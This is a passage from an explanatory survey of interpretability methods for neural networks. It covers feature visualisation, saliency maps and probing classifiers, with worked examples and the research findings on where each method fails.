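A reviewer suggested that the synthetic images may simply be unusual inputs, and that any unusual input would fail. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which shares no categories with the network's training data. Photographs of the same category from these collections still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. So either unusualness isn't the explanation, or synthetic images are far more unusual than these photographs.

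Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. This is a reasonable conclusion for the last layer of InceptionV1, but some of the difference might be harmless. Photographs of aeroplanes share a blue sky as well as wings, and a synthetic image that isolates what activates the unit should leave out the sky. It would then resemble the photographs less, even if it showed exactly what the unit responds to. This explanation is less convincing for the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to parts of objects, such as wings. The experiment also doesn't cover hidden units, for which nobody knows in advance what the visualisation should show.

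Passing the check wouldn't prove that a visualisation is right either. If all cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a unit responds only to grass, a synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass, even though the cow has no effect on the unit. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically, because they are photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while barely affecting its behaviour on ordinary pictures. They therefore advise against using feature visualisation to audit a network that someone else trained, and recommend using it to explore ideas rather than confirm them.

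### What the highest and lowest inputs determine

Even a perfect search would find only the input that produces the unit's highest output and, at best, the one that produces its lowest. Geirhos and colleagues ask how well someone who knows these two inputs and their outputs can predict the unit's output for any other input.

A reader who always guesses that a unit's output for a new input is midway between its highest and lowest values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error if the reader knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. The same is true if the reader also knows that the unit is piecewise affine, like every unit in a ReLU network, or that its output never falls when an input rises. The reader also can't reliably tell whether the output will be closer to the highest or the lowest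 value.

The proof constructs pairs of units with the same extremes. In this version, slightly changed to avoid ties, t measures how far the input extends along some direction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

f₁(t) = 0.02t + 0.98·ReLU(2t − 1)

f₂(t) = 0.02t + 0.98·(1 − ReLU(1 − 2t))

Both outputs rise throughout, from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1. At t = 0.5, f₁ gives 0.01 and f₂ gives 0.99. The first unit responds only to inputs close to its maximum, while the second responds to almost everything in the upper half. Their maximising inputs can't show this difference, but a few photographs from the middle of the range would. The ten photographs that activate each unit most might not show it either, and Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument extends to collections of top-activating photographs.

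The negative result also covers affine units (a weighted sum plus a bias) with more than one input, as the earlier example of two such units showed. This is because the allowed inputs fill a box, so the maximising input shows only the signs of the weights.

On a ball, the two extremes determine the unit completely. Geirhos and colleagues don't prove this, but the derivation is short. Allow all inputs within a distance r of some centre m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the highest output of w·x + b is at m + r·w/|w| and the lowest is at m − r·w/|w|. Let D be the difference between these two inputs, which is 2r·w/|w|. The difference between the two outputs is w·D = 2r|w|, so

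w = (highest output − lowest output)·D / |D|²

b = highest output − w·(maximising input)

If all weights are zero, the unit is constant, so the two outputs are equal. The ball can also lie inside the box. With a radius of 0.5 around a uniformly mid-grey picture, every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The two units in the earlier example, with weights (0.99, −0.01) and (0.01, −0.99), now have different maximising inputs, at about (1.00, 0.495) and (0.505, 0.00) respectively.

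This agrees with the appendix of the paper, which assumes a box throughout. According to a remark there, the negative results for affine units rely on this assumption, and regularisation could make such units predictable even on a box. For example, we can penalise length by maximising w·x − λ|x|² over the box. Each pixel with a positive weight then gets the value wᵢ/(2λ), if λ is large enough to keep this below 1, and the others get 0. Minimising w·x + λ|x|² shows the negative weights in the same way. For the toy unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and λ = 1, the two images are (0.17, 0, 0.505) and (0, 0.01, 0). Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result recovers all three weights.

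So for affine units, the failure comes from the box, not from activation maximisation itself. Using a ball instead gains little in practice, because an affine unit's gradient is already its weight vector, which we can compute without a search. For hidden units, a ball doesn't help. f₁ and f₂ have the same extremes there too, since t can measure position along any direction through the ball.

The theorem is consistent with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. It shows that for every unit a reader predicts correctly, there is another possible unit with the same extremes that the reader would get wrong, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such units. People may do better than chance because trained units tend to behave as people expect, for instance by responding less as an image departs further from the one that maximises their response. Geirhos and colleagues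 leave open how a reader could recognise the exceptions.

If simple units are easier to predict, units that behave almost like weighted sums should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had human interpretability scores. They started the search from photographs that strongly activate each unit and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps, which would be zero for a plain weighted sum. Units with smaller angles in the first steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (correlation of −0.36 between angle and score), but the correlation was weaker over the whole search. The distance of the search path from a straight line was unrelated to the human scores (correlation of 0.02).

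## Saliency maps: scoring the parts of one input

Unlike feature visualisation, a saliency map starts from a particular input, such as a photograph, and scores each part by how much it affects a chosen output. The output is usually a classifier's score for one category, but it can also be the sum of any hidden unit.

### Three kinds of score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the simplest kind of score, the magnitude of the gradient. If s is the chosen output, pixel i gets the score

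|∂s/∂xᵢ|

In a colour picture, a pixel's score is the largest of its three values. The gradient is the local weight vector v(x), so a high score means that a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. They took the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest scores and the background's colours from the lowest 30%, and a segmentation algorithm assigned the remaining pixels to one or the other. With five guesses per picture, their method was wrong 46.4% of the time. The winning entry, whose training data included object locations, was wrong 29.9% of the time. Simonyan and colleagues' network had learned only from category labels, so this is decent evidence that high gradients often lie on the object, although the segmentation algorithm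 also contributed to the result.

A second kind of score, input times gradient, multiplies each gradient by the value of the input:

xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ

The third kind is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. It compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any features. For pictures, the baseline is usually a black image, and for text it can be a list of zeros in place of each token. The score is

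(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

We average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiply the average by the change in input i. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough. The scores always add up to s(x) − s(x′), a property called completeness.

### What the scores show for one linear unit

The unit with weights (3, 4) and no bias gives 25 for three quite different inputs. With a baseline of zero, its scores are as follows:

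| Input | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (9, 16) | (9, 16) |
| (7, 1) | (3, 4) | (21, 4) | (21, 4) |
| (−1, 7) | (3, 4) | (−3, 28) | (−3, 28) |

The gradient is always the weight vector, so this map would look the same for any input. The other two methods give matching scores because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. Their scores add up to the output, 25, and show exactly how much each part of the input contributed.

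Scores that add up exactly to the output can still mislead someone who wants to know what the unit detects. In the microphone example, the weights (1, −1) extract the singer by subtracting the fan. Suppose the singer's sound is 1 and the fan's is 5. The microphones then record 6 and 5, the output is 1, and the scores are 6 and −5. The second microphone doesn't pick up the singer at all, but its score is five times the output in magnitude. If the singer stops, the output is 0 and the scores are 5 and −5. Scoring the sources instead of the microphones would give the singer 1 and the fan 5 − 5 = 0, but this requires knowing how the sources combine in each recording.

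Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such inputs suppressor variables and list the methods that give them importance. These include gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs for altered copies of an input, and SHAP, which approximates the effect of switching an input from its baseline value to its actual one, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could be switched. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age gets a high score. Similarly, a high score for a person's sex may mean that a model is removing the influence of sex from another input. The score correctly shows that the model uses the input, but it doesn't show that the input carries information about the answer.

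The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a unit has weights (−1, 1), so it responds when the left pixel is dark and the right one is bright. For the picture (0, 1), a black baseline gives the scores (0, 1), which credit only the bright pixel, while a white baseline gives (1, 0), which credit only the dark one. Both pairs add up to 1, the difference in output between the picture and either baseline.

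### Where the gradient is zero

The gradient of a hidden unit describes only a small neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If a network's output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there, its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Input times gradient therefore gives x a score of zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the line from 0 to 2 and multiplying that average by 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

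The three methods can also disagree when nothing is flat. The earlier hidden unit that computes A − 2B gives 17 for the input (7, 1):

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 1 | 8 | – |
| input times gradient | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| integrated gradients, baseline zero | 9.8 | 7.2 | 17 |

Input times gradient leaves out 2 of the 17 because of B's bias. Integrated gradients accounts for all 17, but it ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. It uses the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. B is off for the first fifth of the line, where the gradient is (3, 4), and on for the rest, where it is (1, 8), so the average is (1.4, 7.2).

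Different sets of scores can satisfy completeness for the same input. If a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (1, 0) for the input (1, 3), because x₁ is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, are (½, ½), because the output rises only once both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. They argued for integrated gradients by listing desirable properties and claiming that only this method has them all. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to that claim, but it also gives four stricter lists of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies.

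### Testing maps on randomised networks

A map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They tested Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller classifiers of digits and clothing.

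Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds up the results. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

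Input times gradient and integrated gradients fell in between. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in these maps, and the ranking of the pixels by the magnitude of their scores was still similar. But the signs were scrambled, so with signs included the rank correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel has the value zero and gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. (For a plain weighted sum, Adebayo and colleagues give integrated gradients as half of input times weight. This is a slip, since the average of a constant gradient is the gradient itself.)

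Gradients can also trace outlines for reasons unrelated to training. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies the same small set of weights at every position, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the surrounding units are on. That pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so even random weights produce something like an edge detector.

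Later work complicates the verdict on guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the pictures, because a photograph with a single object in the middle can't show whether a method finds the relevant object or just the only one. It uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the relevant object is known in advance. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for each trained network, and neither did so for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights, but that the results depend on how one randomises the weights.

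These tests are easy to pass. The gradient of a linear unit passes because it changes with the weights, even though it is the same for every input and so contains no information about any particular one.

### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that when a method is both complete and linear, a positive score doesn't reliably show that raising an input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't reliably show that the input doesn't matter. People often read scores in these ways. Linear here means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

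A network with one input is enough to see the problem. With a baseline of zero, completeness fixes the score for x = 2 at s(2) − s(0), whatever happens in between:

| Network | Slope at x = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | ½ | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) | −1 | 1 |
| x/2 + ReLU(1 − x) | ½ | 0 |

The first two networks have the same score, but raising x raises one network's output and lowers the other's. The third network behaves exactly like the first for every x above 1, but its score is zero.

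The theorem extends this to any number of inputs under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range around the input that the reader is asking about, which a black image normally does. The possible networks must also be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside this range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Now let a reader use any rule to choose between two hypotheses about the network's behaviour near the input, such as "rising" and "falling", on the basis of the scores. Call the rule's guaranteed chance of being right under the first hypothesis its specificity and under the second its sensitivity. Then

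specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

This is a worst-case result, like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem on feature visualisation, and it leaves open how often trained networks behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded whether the output tended to rise and how much it varied. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results hardly better than chance in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on the images. The image test is harsh, though, because it treats single pixels as the inputs, while most people use a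 saliency map to find a region.

The gradient is still reliable for a small enough change to one input, and all the methods Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the behaviour of a linear network. For anything else, they recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on many altered inputs. Suppose we want to know whether a change of up to 5% in one input can change the output by 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect 92% of the time, with no false positives. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, and for ten inputs it is about 20,000.

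### Correlated inputs and unstable maps

When two inputs always have the same value, a network can use the first, the second or their average and produce the same outputs on real data. For an input of (1, 1), the scores would be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½), respectively. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the network, stable across equally good networks, and complete all at once.

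*Signal or noise?* evaluates saliency maps for networks that classify heart recordings. Maps from networks trained on the same data with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, which should depend on few parts of the recording. The paper treats this as a failure of the maps, because it considers the networks equivalent. But networks with similar accuracy may not be equivalent, and the different maps may each be right about their own network. Either way, a doctor who hopes to learn about the heart can't rely on any one map.

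The paper also points out that a highlighted region is ambiguous. If a map highlights the T-wave, a bump in the recording near the end of each heartbeat, the network may have used the wave's height, its shape, or the time since an earlier part of the beat. Similarly, a map for a single hidden unit can show which part of a photograph affected the unit's output, but a name for the unit would have to specify which property of that part mattered.

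### How much of a map falls in the wrong place

Counting false positives requires knowing where the relevant information is. Gjølbye and colleagues used XAI-TRIS, a set of 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noise. In the harder version, the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, so pixels outside the blocks can help a network cancel the noise inside them. When they gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise in one task, every method got worse except PatternLocal, their own method, which uses a separate pattern for each input.

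Their second benchmark is closer to practice. It uses real brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each, and the network classifies the lesions as compact or irregular. The table gives two error measures. The first is the average distance the scores would have to move to all lie on the lesions, as a fraction of the longest distance in the picture. The second is the share of the total score that lies outside the lesions.

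| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside | Distance, only scores above 0.9 | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient map | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |

With all scores included, integrated gradients did best, but 89% of its total score was outside the lesions. PatternLocal did worse than the edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to keep only scores above 0.9 out of 1. PatternLocal then has the shortest distance, but integrated gradients still has a smaller share of its score outside the lesions, though that share varies enormously between scans. PatternLocal gives one score to a whole patch of pixels, so some of its score inevitably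 spills over the edge of a lesion. The scan results are a good reason to distrust all of these maps, but only a weak reason to prefer PatternLocal.

### When a map can be checked

The scores are easiest to defend for additive networks, whose output is a sum of separate functions of the inputs. Because the inputs don't interact, every method that satisfies completeness and linearity must give an input the same score, which is the value of that input's function minus the function's average over the baseline. But Haufe and colleagues note that additive models can use suppressor variables just as linear ones do, so even here a high score doesn't show that an input is informative about the answer.

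For other networks, a map is more useful as a hypothesis to test. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers parts of a picture and measures how the classifier's output changes, which needs no gradients. If the output falls sharply when the region highlighted by a map is covered, but not when other regions of the same size are, the network probably used something in that region. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may also fall because the network wasn't trained on pictures with holes in them. Comparing several ways of filling the hole helps with this.

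However, covering an input doesn't separate signals from distractors. When the microphones record 6 and 5, setting the second to zero changes the output from 1 to 6. This shows that the calculation uses the second microphone, but that microphone doesn't pick up the singer. A better test removes a source from both recordings. Removing the fan leaves 1 and 0, and the output stays at 1, while removing the singer leaves 5 and 5, and the output drops to 0. The equivalent for a photograph is to edit out an object and everything it affects, such as its shadow, instead of blanking a square.

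The same methods can also score the units of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. The check is cleaner here because researchers can set a unit's output to any value. For the input (7, 1), unit A outputs 25 and unit B outputs 4, and the next unit computes A − 2B = 17. Input times gradient gives A a score of 25 and B a score of −8. Setting B to zero should therefore raise the output by 8, and it does, to 25. The agreement is exact because only a weighted sum lies between these units and the output. With more layers in between, the scores are only predictions, which researchers can test by changing the highest-scoring units and running the network again. In a language model, this can narrow many thousands of units down to the far smaller number that affected the choice of a particular word.

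## Probing: training a classifier to read a named property

In probing, a researcher first picks a property, such as the tense of a sentence, then trains a small classifier to predict it from a layer's activations. With feature visualisation and saliency maps, a person instead has to find a name for what a unit responds to.

### How a probe works

The standard procedure goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*:

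1. Choose a property and collect inputs with labels that show whether each one has it.
2. Run the inputs through the trained network and record one layer's activations, h, for each input.
3. Fit a weight vector w and a bias b that predict the labels from h, without changing the network.
4. Measure the accuracy on inputs that the probe has not seen.

For a property that is either present or absent, the most common choice is logistic regression:

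P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained each probe to classify photographs, which was also the network's own task. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, a probe after the first block 94%, and a probe after the last block 31%. The error falls because later layers put the information in a form that a weighted sum can use more easily. Those layers can't contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, since they compute everything from the pixels.

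A probe can score well even on an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while all the network's weights were still random. Anyone who reports a probe's accuracy therefore needs a baseline, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

A linear probe is a weighted sum, so it has the same form as a unit, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts a probe's direction as a unit. Unlike an ordinary unit, a probe is trained on labels that fix what its output is supposed to mean. In logistic regression, the sum w·h + b estimates the logarithm of the odds that the property is present. A sum of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. As with the bird unit from the beginning, this depends on the base rate. If half of the training examples had the property but only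 one input in a thousand has it in practice, the same sum means a probability of about 2%.

The probe's weights are still a filter, though, not a picture of the property.

### Regression or difference of means

A simpler way to find a direction for a property is to average the activations of the inputs that have it, average those of the inputs that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. The result usually differs from the direction that regression finds.

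Suppose a layer has two units and the property is "past tense". The average activations are (0, 0) for present-tense sentences and (2, 1) for past-tense sentences. The first unit also has noise e, unrelated to tense, and the second has noise e + f, where e and f are independent, each with variance 1. The difference of means is (2, 1), but regression gives a direction proportional to (3, −1), because subtracting some of the second unit cancels part of the shared noise e.

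If the noise is Gaussian, both tenses are equally common and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, the results are as follows:

| Direction | Weighted sum | Gap between the averages | Noise variance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regression | 3h₁ − h₂ | 5 | 5 | 87% |
| difference of means | 2h₁ + h₂ | 5 | 10 | 79% |
| first unit alone | h₁ | 2 | 1 | 84% |

Regression gives the best linear detector, but someone who read its weights as a description would conclude that the second unit's activation falls in the past tense, when it rises. The difference of means correctly shows how both units' activations change, but it is a worse detector than the first unit alone.

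An appendix to a paper by the company Goodfire, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes this in the terms that Haufe and colleagues introduced for brain recordings: a least-squares probe is a filter and the difference of means is a pattern.

The choice of direction matters when someone wants to delete a property instead of detecting it. Suppose we remove the regression direction by projecting every activation vector onto the perpendicular line, which runs along (1, 3). The sum h₁ + 3h₂ still has a gap of 5 between the tenses, with a noise variance of 25, so a new probe is right 69% of the time. As Fel and colleagues put it, removing the filter removes only the information that one detector uses. If we remove the difference of means instead, only the direction (1, −2) is left. The gap along it is 2 − 2 = 0, so no linear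 probe can do better than chance.

The difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of inputs. If the past-tense sentences are longer, for example, part of the direction represents length rather than tense.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe's high accuracy may come from its own training. A probe that labels words by part of speech, for example, could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. It would only need activations that identify the word, and nearly all activations in a language model do.

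Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, so "walk" might always count as a preposition, and train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task because the tags are random. Hewitt and Liang subtract the control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.

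They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The first two rows use default settings. In the other two, they restricted the probe to ten dimensions:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| linear, restricted | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

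The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a lot, probably because a fairly small number of common words make up most of any text.

The remedy is to make the probe less able to memorise. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights all helped at some settings with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the usual method, did not reliably help. Control tasks can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but the gap between their accuracy on the real task and on the control task was larger on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may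 only mean that the probe can identify individual words more easily there.

Control tasks are still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). They assume that only the probe can learn random tags, because the network can't have encoded them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which gets the property out of a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random tags. By the logic of control tasks, that would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise. A random tag is a function of the word, and the activations encode the word, so they account for part of the control score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning a probe against a control task by measuring how briefly the labels can be described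 given the activations. Under this measure, a probe that has to memorise a long list produces a longer description.

### When the network doesn't use the property

Suppose the probe is sound and the property really is in the activations. The network may still ignore it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probed networks for a property they knew was useless for the networks' task. The task was to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They trained one version of each network only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help, and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They trained probes to tell past from present. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.79% of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.93% when it hadn't,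 where guessing would give 50%. The probe could not have achieved this by memorising verbs, because no verb appeared in both its training and test sentences.

Most of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.07% and 63.75%. Little in the training task pushed the network to discard information already in its inputs. In an artificial version, the task was to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, and half of the strings had a "c" inserted at random. A probe could still detect the "c" far better than chance, although less well in smaller networks.

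One remedy is to train a second network on the control dataset, in which the property never varies. If a probe does as well on that network, its accuracy isn't evidence that the task needs the property. But training a new network is rarely possible with a large language model. The other remedy is to delete the property from the activations and see what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words.

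They train a linear probe for the property, project the activations onto the space orthogonal to its weight vectors, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label, because each step removes only the directions that one probe uses, and other directions can still carry the property, as in the example with two units. They then feed the altered activations into BERT's final step, which predicts the word. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

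With intact activations, BERT's word prediction was right 94% of the time. The table shows what was left of this:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
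| coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting this information does not harm the model's predictions. Probes identify fine-grained part of speech only slightly more accurately, but deleting that information ruins the predictions, doing far more damage than deleting random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion (0.09), though six is a very small sample.

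The row for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence. BERT's activation vectors have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, whichever ones are removed. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, removing the property and removing random directions both reduced accuracy to 4.67%. They still count grammatical relations among the properties that BERT uses.

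In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which makes the task rather artificial. With the word hidden, deleting the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.46%. The effect is still tiny. It also concerns only the last step of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries.

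### When the probe reads a correlated property

A probe trained to find one property may rely on another that tends to occur with it, which is unsurprising if the second property makes the probe more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the probe could identify the first property perfectly without using the second.

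Their proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Logistic regression on separable data also ends up at this boundary under mild conditions if it trains for long enough. For example, suppose the first coordinate of the activations carries the property and the second carries something else. The training set has two points with the property, (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without it, (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four points correctly. The second coordinate averages zero in both groups, so it isn't correlated with the property.

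A boundary based only on the first coordinate passes within a distance of 1 of the nearest points. The boundary where h₁ + h₂ = 0 stays about 1.41 away from all four, so training prefers it, and the probe gives both coordinates equal weight. It will then be wrong about a new input at (1, −2), which has the property. The second coordinate gets its weight because it agrees with the labels at the two points closest to the boundary. (The difference of means is (4, 0) here, which is correct, but it too would go wrong if the second coordinate differed between the groups on average.)

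This is a serious problem for amnesic probing, because removing the probe's direction also removes part of the other property. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that they knew did not use the property being removed. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never", which are more common in contradictions. They trained the classifier only on examples that all had the same value of this property, so the classifier had no reason to use it. Removing negation with the same repeated projections should therefore not have affected the classifier's accuracy, but accuracy fell to that of random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier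 depended on negation.

Comparing the damage with that from removing random directions, as in the BERT experiment, doesn't protect against this error, since random directions seldom match what the task needs. Stopping early doesn't protect against it either. In an artificial task with a moderately strong correlation, the classifier's predictions had become sensitive to the unwanted property by about 25 percentage points when its accuracy began to drop. So the result for parts of speech in BERT may partly reflect other things that the projections deleted. The result for phrase boundaries is safer, because a removal that deletes too much and still does no harm is, if anything, stronger evidence that the last step doesn't need the property.

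As a check, Kumar and colleagues look at the examples in which the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without negation words. For a classifier f, they compute

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy(f) / accuracy(clean classifier)|

on these examples alone. The clean classifier comes from training data in which the correlated property never varies. If it gets 90% of them right and f gets 45%, the score is 0.5. The same check works for a probe, with the roles of the two properties reversed. They also recommend pairs of texts that differ in one property and are otherwise the same. Such pairs break the correlation directly, but only as far as their author has thought of everything that goes along with the property.

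### How few units are enough

An ordinary probe can use every unit in the layer, so it doesn't show whether one unit or thousands encode the property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues use sparse probes, which have at most k nonzero weights. With k = 1, the probe applies a threshold to a single unit's activation.

Choosing the units is hard because a layer of 4,096 units contains more than 11 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first keep the units whose average output differs most between inputs with and without the property. From these they either find the best set exactly, which is feasible for small k, or train a probe, drop the units with the smallest weights, and repeat. The first step discards units that would help only by cancelling noise. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, but it makes the remaining units easier to interpret.

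In the past-tense example, a probe using one unit is right 84% of the time, and a probe using two is right 87% of the time. The property is therefore mostly readable from the first unit, although it also affects the second. If accuracy rises steeply as the probe uses more units, the property is spread over several of them.

Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for over 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers tended to represent a property with a combination of a few units that each respond to many unrelated things. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated units for broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. Larger models needed fewer units on average, but this varied a lot between properties. Some properties gained a dedicated unit as the model grew, some split into finer properties, and others didn't change.

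They score probes with F1, which combines precision (how often the property is present when the probe reports it) and recall (how many of the cases with the property the probe finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

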